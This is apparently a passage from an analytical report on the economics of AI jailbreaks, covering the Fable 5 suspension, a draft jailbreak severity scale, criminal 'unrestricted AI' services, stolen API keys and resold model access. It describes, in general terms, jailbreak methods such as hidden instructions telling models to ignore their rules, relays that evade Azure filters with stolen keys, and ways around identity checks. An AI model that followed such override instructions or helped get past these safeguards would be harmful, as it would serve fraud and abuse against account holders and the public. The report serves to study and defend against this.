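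Now suppose that the company behind B strengthens its safeguards. The crime that requires 80 becomes impossible, but it would become possible again if either company dropped its safeguards. A's safeguards provided no marginal deterrence for that crime while B's were weak. They now help prevent it even though A hasn't changed, so the credit one company's safeguards deserve can depend on what another company does.

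Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard for all leading developers, based on defences that several already use, rather than concluding that strong safeguards are pointless. In the example, this would mean strengthening B, but it would do nothing about C. If C's ability rose to 80, strengthening B would no longer prevent the middle crime.

To apply the weakest-model argument to a particular crime, FAR.AI would have to show that the easily broken models are good enough for it, but its test did not check whether the answers were correct. Anthropic's side needs evidence that the strongest model's extra ability makes a difference in real attacks, that enough of that ability remains after the jailbreak, and that open-weight models won't soon catch up. Neither side can estimate how much crime safeguards prevent without knowing how many blocked attackers switch to another model.

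### The suspension of Fable 5

The United States government ran into this problem after Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. On June 12, it placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report. In one case, Fable 5 had identified a vulnerability and written code showing how to exploit it. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reportedly reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is a good reason to think adversaries could get the same output, but it leaves open whether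 the output would help them.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. The jailbreak was therefore worth nothing to the fraudster, because the alternative was worth as much as the jailbroken model.

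Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders reached a similar one. Moussouris read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her privately. She wrote in Luta Security's post that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By her account, Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. The scripts may include the exploit demonstration that Anthropic described, because a convincing way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

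Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good" compared with others they used every day. CyberScoop notes that the controls did not cover Daybreak, an OpenAI model with similar abilities. The controls may have been meant to keep such help from foreign attackers, but those attackers could have switched to another model. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, criticized the lack of clear and consistent rules for imposing them.

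The evidence that the jailbreak was harmless relies on known and planted flaws, which are a poor test of whether a technique unlocks rare abilities because weaker models can often find them too. Equal results from Haiku and Fable 5 on easy flaws do not show how Fable 5 would have responded to the same technique on a difficult, unknown one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos-level models. The government would have had stronger grounds for worry if Amazon had found a flaw that the other models missed.

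In the same week, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, which raises the same issue. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that Fable 5's own answers contained only public information. If so, the prompts were worth nothing to an attacker with a search engine, whether or not they count as a jailbreak. Pliny said the prompts had produced useful information on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives.

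The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Four days earlier, the government had let some American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Mythos 5, the less guarded model, therefore returned first, to a small group of known users.

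Fable 5 returned with the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique but also flags more harmless requests. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one could affect many people. If customers sent ten million coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, 10,000 more requests a day would go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Moussouris had warned that any attempt to block the technique would make the model worse at defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened. Most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5, she wrote, while attackers can keep using open-weight and foreign models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a similar obstacle, in which a classifier moved the conversation from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during the author's search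 for research on jailbreaks.

Moussouris's two complaints are in tension. If other models can do the same work as Fable 5, a defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 loses as little as a blocked attacker does. If Fable 5 is much better, the defender loses more, but the safeguard also keeps something valuable from attackers. She could answer that attackers can switch models more freely, since a hospital's security team may not be allowed to send its code to a foreign model. Harmless requests are also probably far more common than attacks, so a small loss on each could still add up to more than the harm prevented. Anthropic's own tests suggest that the classifier prevents almost no harm by blocking Amazon's particular technique, so to justify even a modest burden on defenders, it would have to block related attacks that do yield something new.

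### Scoring a jailbreak against its alternatives

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

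A reviewer first assesses capability gain, which is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already get from scanners, public hacking tools and other AI models. If the gain is zero, the reviewer stops there. The jailbreak tax also affects this score, which falls if only some of the answers work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

If there is some gain, the reviewer adds the scores for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. Breadth scores zero if the technique works on only one vulnerability. Discoverability gets full marks if the technique is public and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. The total sets a minimum level, which the reviewer can raise but not lower. The reviewer might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software, or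 if the company had no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and put a huge number of systems at risk. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. Getting the same output from a jailbroken model today would be a capability gain of zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

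By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would rate at or near CJS-0, since much weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic didn't publish a level for it, but classified all Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

The four criteria correspond roughly to the terms in the attacker's decision. Capability gain is the jailbreak's advantage over the best alternative, breadth affects how many people can use it and how often, and ease of weaponization reflects the cost of each use. Discoverability is related to the cost of finding the technique, but greater discoverability raises the severity score and lowers the price. A public jailbreak gets the highest discoverability score although nobody needs to pay for it, while a secret one scores zero on that criterion and may be very valuable to its owner. A serious jailbreak can therefore be free, and a high asking price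 doesn't prove that a jailbreak is severe.

Because severity scores measure a jailbreak against the alternatives, every cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0 if a company released an equally capable model without safeguards, even though attackers would be better off than before. Scores could therefore fall either because safeguards had improved or because they no longer mattered. Reviewers would also have to decide whether a rival model counts as an available tool if using it for the task requires a $58 jailbreak. If it does, one company's weak safeguards would lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of other companies' models.

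Resilient Cyber makes a different criticism, that Anthropic's scale leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does more damage in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Resilient Cyber compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organizations used CVSS ratings for years to decide what to repair first, but the ratings don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected computer is.

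Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies drafting the scale make the models it would rate, and suggests handing it to an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. According to AI Frontiers, developers already dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide for themselves when to act. In the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic would have benefited from a low score for Amazon's jailbreak, but without a score that the government trusted, a jailbreak of routine abilities led to the suspension of the entire model.

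Some scales give the alternatives less weight. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, the company that buys jailbreaks, describes a scale from 0 to 10 based on breadth, flexibility and the danger of the answers. On that scale, a jailbreak that reliably produced a dangerous recipe could keep a high score even after the recipe became easy to find elsewhere. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed another rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria.

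## What criminals charge for jailbreak prompts and uncensored models

Sellers on criminal forums advertise unrestricted AI tools for as little as $8 a month, far less than the $58 that FAR.AI spent for each jailbreak it found for Grok. Few outsiders have bought the tools and checked whether they work, and those who did usually found a well-known model under a new name.

### The market of 2023

The most thorough test dates from the market's first year. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) collected 13,353 listings that sellers posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings, covering 14 services, advertised a "Malla", the paper's term for a malicious application built on a language model. The first of these appeared in April 2023, and their number grew from two to 12 during July and August.

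The researchers asked each seller for a free copy and paid only if they didn't get one. They obtained nine services, two of them free. Three other sellers took payment and sent nothing, so three of the ten payments were wasted. Another seller became suspicious when the researchers asked what the product could do, and refused to deal with them.

They then sent each service 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites, three times each. The last column of the table shows how often a request for code produced code that compiled, meaning a computer could at least process it as a program.

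| Service (2023) | Asking price | Built on | Code requests that produced code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt for ChatGPT | 29% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
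| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | 21% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompt for ChatGPT | 11% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Unknown | Paid for, never received |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Unknown to the testers | Paid for, never received |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Unknown | Paid for, never received |

Eight of the nine working services relied on OpenAI. Five used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, in most cases with a jailbreak prompt. Three used the older Davinci models, which the researchers class as uncensored because they produced harmful content without a jailbreak. The ninth, FreedomGPT, ran on an uncensored open-weight model. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT passed the buyer's requests to Davinci with no added prompt, so their customers had paid for a small program that connected them to a model any OpenAI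 customer could use. Three of the services stopped working when OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models in January 2024, and by March five of the nine had gone.

Higher prices did not mean better quality. Evil-GPT cost $10 and produced usable code far more often than BadGPT, which cost $120 a month. The researchers never received the most expensive service, which cost $199 a month. They point out that even this was only half the price of a $399 ready-made computer worm. But the comparison doesn't show that AI had made malware cheaper, because the $199 was a monthly fee for a service that was never delivered.

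The better services were not very good either. The researchers asked all nine for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software and got 50, of which 22 compiled and none worked. They also showed phishing emails to 83 people, who recognized 78% of those written by the services and 69% of those criminals had written before GPT-3.5 existed. Free jailbreak prompts from public websites could produce content very similar to what the paid services offered.

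WormGPT is the only service whose income anyone has traced. Lin, Cui and colleagues found 84 payments to its Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses between July 20 and September 12, 2023, and put the total at $28,325. That total appears to be a mistake. They list receipts of 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether and value them at $26,783 and $1,542. This would put the price of a bitcoin at about $111,000, when it was trading between roughly $25,000 and $30,000. The two dollar amounts look like the prices of one bitcoin and one ether. If so, WormGPT took in about $10,200, or $121 per payment, which is close to its advertised price of €109 a month.

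Either total, unlike an advertisement, shows that people paid. It is less clear whether they received anything, since other buyers also complained on forums that nothing had arrived.

### WormGPT's successors

The original WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model that its developer said he had further trained on malware and phishing texts. He shut WormGPT down in August 2023, after the journalist Brian Krebs revealed his identity. Other sellers soon took over the name. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes the name as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and finds that the current versions share no code with the original.

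Researchers at the security company Cato Networks examined two of these versions, advertised in October 2024 and February 2025. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, the earlier one used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the later one used Grok. In both cases the seller had added hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its rules. The seller of the Grok version also told the model to keep those instructions secret, so a researcher jailbroke it to read them, CyberScoop reported.

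Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried a version called WormGPT 4, which has been on sale since September 2025. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life. On request, it wrote a ransom note and a working script that encrypted all the PDF files on a Windows computer. Its sellers would not say which model they used. The lifetime price equals only 4.4 monthly payments, so the sellers probably didn't expect customers, or the service, to last long.

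Xanthorox cost much more, at $300 a month, and its seller claimed to run an uncensored model on private servers. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro tested it in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Ciancaglini and Sancho later surveyed the market in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* and concluded that Xanthorox was almost certainly passing requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. Google has also described it as relying on jailbroken commercial models. The seller had a reason to lie, because customers who knew this might expect Google to cut the service off.

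The best-documented recent product is Kriminal. For ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, researchers read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. According to the code, Kriminal used Grok as its main model and Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 as specialists, and offered Claude for long documents. Subscriptions cost $12.99 to $99 a month, and a message to Grok cost ten cents. FreedomGPT charged the same per message in 2023 for a far weaker model.

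Kriminal advertised more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages on its home page. If those figures are accurate, the average user had sent about eight messages. At ten cents each, the messages would have brought in $1,840 in total, although some subscribers may have paid for messages they never sent.

The cheapest subscription in these reports is MessiahGPT's, which starts at $8 a month after 50 free questions. Its operator claims to have trained the model from scratch with no safety training. Trellix could not verify this claim for *Weaponized AI* (2026). A model trained from scratch would be surprising at that price, since training a competitive one takes enormous resources and the other sellers whose products researchers analyzed had all used models made by others.

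| Product | Asking price | Date | Built on | Tested by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT versions examined by Cato | Not reported for each version | October 2024, February 2025 | Mixtral; Grok | Yes, to identify the model |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | July 2025 | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2 | Yes, by Unit 42 |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month, $220 for life | September 2025 | Undisclosed | Yes, by Unit 42 |
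| Xanthorox | $300 a month | 2025 | Mainstream models, probably including Google's | Yes, by Trend Micro |
| APEX AI | $100 a month | April 2026 | Unknown | No |
| Another WormGPT copy | $15 or $50 a month | June 2026 | Unknown | No |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | 2026 | Its own model, according to the seller | Seen running, claims unverified |
| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | 2026 | Grok, with Claude, Mistral and Llama | Code read and tool questioned |
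| Custom AI systems | $1,500 to over $8,000 | June 2026 | Depends on the order | No |

ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* is the source for the custom systems. It describes a seller offering to build complete AI products to order. Private installations of WormGPT-style tools are similarly priced. The Record gives €5,000 (then about $5,790) for a private set-up and €60 to €100 a month for ordinary access. It presents these as typical prices for the newer tools, but Enterprise Security Tech attributes the same range to the original WormGPT, so the €5,000 may be a 2023 price that reporters have repeated.

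### Prompts on their own, and the talk about Fable 5

Most of these sellers charge for a service that includes the use of a model and usually some anonymity. Prices for jailbreak prompts alone are much harder to find. In 2023 CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which were little more than prompts, cost ten of a forum's own tokens each. The only price information for 2026 is a forum user's general remark, quoted in ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), that low-cost prompts were on sale through messaging channels and automated chat accounts. ZeroFox also found one seller who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Claude Opus 4.8, but stated no price.

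ZeroFox published its report on June 16, a week after Anthropic released Fable 5. The forum user who mentioned the low-cost prompts also asked whether anyone had tested a jailbreak on the new models. ZeroFox found no offers for Fable 5 in the messaging channels it watched. But on June 10, a Russian-speaking forum member claimed to have extracted the model's built-in instructions and bypassed its restrictions on security topics. He gave away the file, a demonstration and an explanation.

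Nobody has reported testing that file. Like Pliny's prompts, it may have changed how the model responded without getting past the separate classifiers. The lack of offers is also weak evidence, because sellers had only three days to find and advertise a jailbreak before Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12.

Some forum members had already lost interest in Fable 5. One said it was smarter than the alternatives but useless to them if they couldn't bypass its restrictions. He recommended getting an account meant for verified security professionals instead.

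### How investigators get their figures

Most reports start with advertisements that security company staff copy from criminal forums, where they keep accounts. Fewer investigators buy the product or use a free trial, and fewer still work out what is inside it. Lin, Cui and colleagues did so by reading source code and watching network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier to recognize a model by its style, using about 15,000 answers from six possible models. It was right about 87% of the time in tests. ThreatDown and Cato got much of their information by questioning the tools. This is weaker evidence because a seller can program a tool to give any answer, so ThreatDown relied mainly on Kriminal's code.

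Rapid7 treats the prices it reports only as a rough guide, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them. Some sellers also charge for tools that others give away. KawaiiGPT is free, and Unit 42 set it up in under five minutes. It wrote phishing messages, ransom notes and simple attack scripts, though its code was less complex than WormGPT 4's.

Repetition can make the evidence for a price look stronger than it is. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, took its $8 price for MessiahGPT from a news site, which had taken it from published research. A reader who saw all three accounts might think that three people had checked the price independently.

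The companies that publish these reports sell protection against the threats they describe, which gives them a reason to choose the most alarming examples and count them generously. Trellix calls APEX AI a "nation-state-grade attack planning service" in a heading, then says that outsiders can't verify whether it works as advertised. The seller describes APEX AI as regular artificial intelligence and warns that serious work with it takes skill. ThreatDown ends its article about Kriminal by offering a longer report and telling readers that they have six months to prepare. The companies' incentive doesn't make their technical findings wrong, and anyone can check evidence such as a line of website code.

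Large counts of posts do not measure how many products are for sale. In the first half of 2026, Flashpoint, another security company, recorded more than 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found just 32 listings related to uncensored models on the three forums it studied.

University researchers have less to gain from raising alarm. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat posts covering over 15 years. They found that forum users were very interested in AI, but that it had done little to disrupt ordinary cybercrime. Those who adopted AI mostly used mainstream products. The researchers think the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack is overstated, and they found encouraging evidence that safeguards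 were limiting new kinds of harm. Their study doesn't cover organized crime groups or states, which may behave differently.

### Why the prices are so low

One possible explanation is that safeguards are easy to beat, so nobody can charge much for beating them. Cisco Talos, a security research group, studied how attackers had used AI and saw no sophisticated tricks. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. But attackers who gave up after a refusal would have left less for investigators to find. ReliaQuest, by contrast, quotes a forum user who complained that GPT models had become more censored with each update and had long been unusable as a result.

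If ease of attack set the price, jailbreaks for well-guarded models should cost more than those for weakly guarded ones. FAR.AI's estimates for Grok and Claude Fable 5 differ by a factor of more than 200, so the price gap should be easy to see, but no report gives prices for comparable jailbreaks of both. Kriminal charges 15 cents for a message to Claude and ten for one to Grok, but the difference may only reflect what the companies charge for using the models. ThreatDown also does not report whether Kriminal's Claude option answers criminal requests. Kriminal's reliance on Grok fits FAR.AI's finding that Grok is the easiest of the leading models to break. Ease of attack may therefore explain jailbreak prices for the models that sellers choose, without explaining much about the ones they avoid.

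Fake goods would also keep prices down, for the reasons Herley and Florêncio gave for stolen cards. In the *Malla* study, three of the ten payments bought nothing, and the prices of the working services bore no clear relation to their quality. Ten payments are too few for a reliable rate, and some sellers may have cheated because they suspected the buyers were researchers. Still, a 30% chance of being cheated should lower a buyer's offer by only 30%. Even if eight sellers in ten were cheats, fraud could explain why a service worth $100 sells for $20, but not why one worth thousands would sell for $8.

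If fear of being cheated were the main thing keeping prices low, sellers who offer generous free trials should be able to charge more. MessiahGPT offers 50 free questions, yet it is among the cheapest services in the table. A better test would compare prices for the same product when a forum holds the buyer's money until delivery and when it doesn't, but nobody seems to have published one.

Because jailbreak prompts and uncensored models cost almost nothing to copy, competition should push their prices down towards the cost of running the service, however much the originals cost to develop. A seller charging $50 a month would need 284 customers for one month to recover $14,200, FAR.AI's lower limit for the cost of jailbreaking the best-guarded models, before paying for computing. A rival who copied the prompt would have no development cost to recover and could undercut the seller.

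There is good evidence of copying. Lin, Li and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, and confirmed a random sample of 84. They also found experienced forum members sharing scripts to help newcomers build their own replacements for WormGPT and FraudGPT. According to SiliconANGLE, ThreatDown counted 6,644 models with labels such as "uncensored", which were downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days. The lower count is unsurprising, because ThreatDown included only models whose publishers had labelled them this way, while Lin, Li and colleagues also traced unlabelled ones through their training data and parent models. Many of the downloads have nothing to do with crime. The most popular model in the academic study, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose one that Mistral released without moderation.

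The prices of custom work support the same explanation. Sellers ask $1,500 to over $8,000 for a system built for one buyer's call centre or fraud operation, and such a system is hard to resell. Buyers run at least as great a risk of being cheated on such an order as on a $15 subscription, so fake goods can't account for the difference in price. These are only asking prices, and they cover many hours of labour, but sellers can charge much more for labour that each customer needs anew than for a prompt that the next seller will copy.

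Prices under the WormGPT name fell from €109 a month in 2023 to $50 in 2025 and as little as $15 in 2026. Copying would predict this decline, but the decline is limited evidence of copying because the sellers and models were different each time, and running a model of a given quality became much cheaper over the same period. To tell whether prices are low because jailbreaks are copied or because safeguards are easy to beat, an investigator would have to track the price of a single jailbreak of a well-guarded model from its first private sale until everyone had it. The price should start high and collapse if copying is the cause, but should be low from the first day if the safeguard was easy to beat.

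Buyers' modest needs also limit the price. A fraudster who wants a fluent email in a foreign language gains almost nothing from using the best model. If most buyers are like this, they should prefer a reliable weaker model to an unreliable strong one. ReliaQuest does report forum users moving to uncensored open-weight models because they are predictable, private and good enough. According to Paubox's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, attackers mostly used AI to write well-known kinds of malware. For the typical technique, 55 existing malicious programs already did the same thing. Hughes and colleagues likewise found that unskilled criminals got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had.

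Xanthorox is a partial exception. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged it more powerful than any uncensored model people could download and run themselves, and its seller asked six times as much as WormGPT 4's. Some customers may therefore pay for quality. Lin, Cui and colleagues traced WormGPT's income, but no one has done the same for Xanthorox, so it is unclear how many people bought it.

The last possibility is that the owners of valuable jailbreaks keep them private, so only the less useful ones reach the forums. Working jailbreaks can exist without being publicly offered. In the same week that ZeroFox found no Fable 5 jailbreaks for sale, 0DIN had eleven that worked on the model, although they may all have been narrow. But 0DIN buys from researchers who are willing to report what they find, so its collection does not show that criminals were holding similar ones back.

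Sophos' *AI in the underground* acknowledges that some criminals may be testing AI quietly and staying out of forum discussions. The public record cannot show how many there are or what their jailbreaks would be worth. Evidence about these private jailbreaks would have to come from sources such as seized computers or an AI company's records of an attack. If investigators kept finding techniques there that nobody had advertised, forum prices would cover only the jailbreaks that criminals did not think worth keeping private.

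## What stolen and resold access costs

An attacker with a private jailbreak still needs an account to use it. They can open one, steal one or rent time on someone else's, and they need another whenever the company closes it.

Suppose an account costs *P*, each session of prohibited requests has a chance *b* of ending in a ban, and a share *s* of the sessions gives the attacker what they wanted. The account lasts 1/*b* sessions on average, of which *s*/*b* succeed, so

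cost per successful session = *P* × *b* / *s*

If an account costs $30, 10% of sessions end in a ban and 50% succeed, the average account cost per successful session is $30 × 0.1 / 0.5 = $6. If the company closed the account after every session, the cost would be $60, still less than the $70 that a jailbreak was worth to the fraudster in the earlier example. To raise it further, the company would have to make accounts more expensive or lower the success rate.

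DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a website selling ready-made accounts with AWS, Amazon's cloud service, at asking prices of $30, $45 or $70. Customers can use Claude and other models through AWS.

No AI company seems to publish how often a session of prohibited requests ends in a ban. The nearest figure concerns a different kind of abuse. According to Didit, an identity-verification company, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. That is about 670 exchanges per account, or 4.5 cents per exchange if each account cost $30. An account that kept asking for help with weapons would probably not last as long.

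### Storm-2139

The best-documented sellers of stolen access are a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. In late July 2024, the company discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited content. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense.

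Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several companies and built a "hacking-as-a-service" scheme on them. Microsoft doesn't know how the group obtained every key, but its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members collected credentials that customers had left publicly exposed. Some members wrote the tools, and others supplied them to users, often at several levels of service and price. The users needed no programming skill. They typed a description into a simple program, and a relay server passed it to Azure with a stolen key attached. They made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities.

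Azure's safeguards still applied to requests made with stolen keys. Azure filters both prompts and results, rewrites some prompts to make them safer, and looks for patterns of abuse in each customer's use. The group still had to get past the filters, and its software helped by reporting which prompts had been rejected. But the stolen keys weakened enforcement against accounts. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain before cutting off access. Here the customer was a victim of the theft, and the person making the images risked no account of their own.

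Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the scheme. After the filings became public in January, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It was preparing to refer people to the police in the United States and elsewhere. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no news coverage after January 2025, and nobody seems to have reported a final judgment.

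Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the action with cutting off the group's revenue, but gives no figure for that revenue or for the prices users paid. One emailed tip described a relay with more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have been trying to get a rival in trouble. In its complaint, Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million for 2,500 acts. Those amounts come from a copyright statute and aren't based on what the access sold for.

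In an earlier case, a Vietnam-based group called Storm-1152 had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023 and reported that sign-ups immediately fell by about 60%. The group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024. Legal action can evidently shrink the supply of accounts, at least for a while, but we don't know how much it raised their price or how many buyers found another seller.

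### The resale market in 2026

Many people who buy resold access today don't want to use it for anything prohibited. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so developers there reach it through relays called transfer stations, which forward their requests through accounts registered abroad. Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that these relays usually charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar.

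Some relay operators open accounts in bulk to collect free credit, or divide one flat-rate subscription among many customers. Others use stolen payment cards. Willison (2026) describes operators who pay for usage and then get their bank to reverse the charge. According to the security company Sysdig, attackers also scan the internet for AI systems that businesses have left unprotected, check what each can do, and resell access. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that one marketplace for hijacked access offers discounts of 40–60%. *Free tokens for sale*, by the identity-security company Okta, describes a much cheaper reseller of Claude that pools accounts with free credit.

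| Access on offer | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude through a transfer station | Usually 10–30% of list price | Qian |
| Claude through pooled accounts with free credit | 5–15% of list price | Okta |
| Access hijacked from businesses | 40–60% of list price | Techzine |
| API keys for several models | 20% of list price | ReliaQuest |
| Ready-made AWS account | $30, $45 or $70 | DomainTools |
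| Account for verified security teams | $140, rising to $600 | ReliaQuest |

The second row allows a rough estimate of what accounts cost a reseller. In July 2026 Amazon was giving new AWS customers $100 in credit, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Resold at 5–15% of list price, $200 of credit brings in $10 to $30. Unless the reseller has other income, each account must cost it less than that, including losses to bans. At $10 an account, the $6 session in the first example would cost $2.

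However, the reseller may well have other income. A relay operator can read everything that passes through, and several Chinese developers have said the real profit comes from selling these records, which other companies can use to train models. Qian could not confirm how common this is.

Operators can also cheat by sending requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays in which researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found many doing this. On a medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, compared with 84% for the real one. An attacker who bought that access would lose more than half of the real model's score, which is more than the average jailbreak took away even from Haiku 4.5.

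### What the victims pay

The owner of a stolen key pays list price for everything the thief's customers use and has little chance of getting the money back. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 in April. IBM's *LLMjacking* reports that a startup that normally paid $180 a month ran up $82,000 in charges in two days. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. Unit 42 investigated cases in which attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them.

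These bills are far larger than the thieves' income. If a relay sold $1 million of usage at 10% of list price, it would take in $100,000. The bills are also a poor measure of jailbreaking, because they include charges for ordinary programming by customers who only wanted a discount. Even in the Storm-2139 case, seven alleged users were still listed as unnamed defendants, and three of them did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

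Stolen credentials are so plentiful that sellers give some away as advertising. Okta examined one free collection, released in August 2026 and taken from 5,871 infected computers. It contained 164 unexpired Anthropic session tokens, which can keep a user logged in without a password, and 24 working API keys for four other AI services. Not every token would have let a thief in, because some companies cancel stolen sessions or accept connections only from known addresses. Customers can also limit their losses by capping the spending on each key.

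### Identity checks and vetted accounts

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. If every account needed a different real person, a banned attacker would have to find another person as well as another email address.

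Sellers already offer ways around such checks. Rapid7 found advertisements for faked selfies and video, and Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. Qian gives a price only for another market, in which traders sold iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each, for use with Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identifies people by their eyes. If a borrowed identity added $30 to the price of a $30 account, the cost per successful session in the first example would rise from $6 to $12.

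There is no sign yet that Anthropic's check has made resold access more expensive. Qian's prices date from May, a month after the check began, and Kirk still found discounts of 70–90% in September. But the check covers only some users, and nobody seems to have published prices for a Claude account from both before and after it began.

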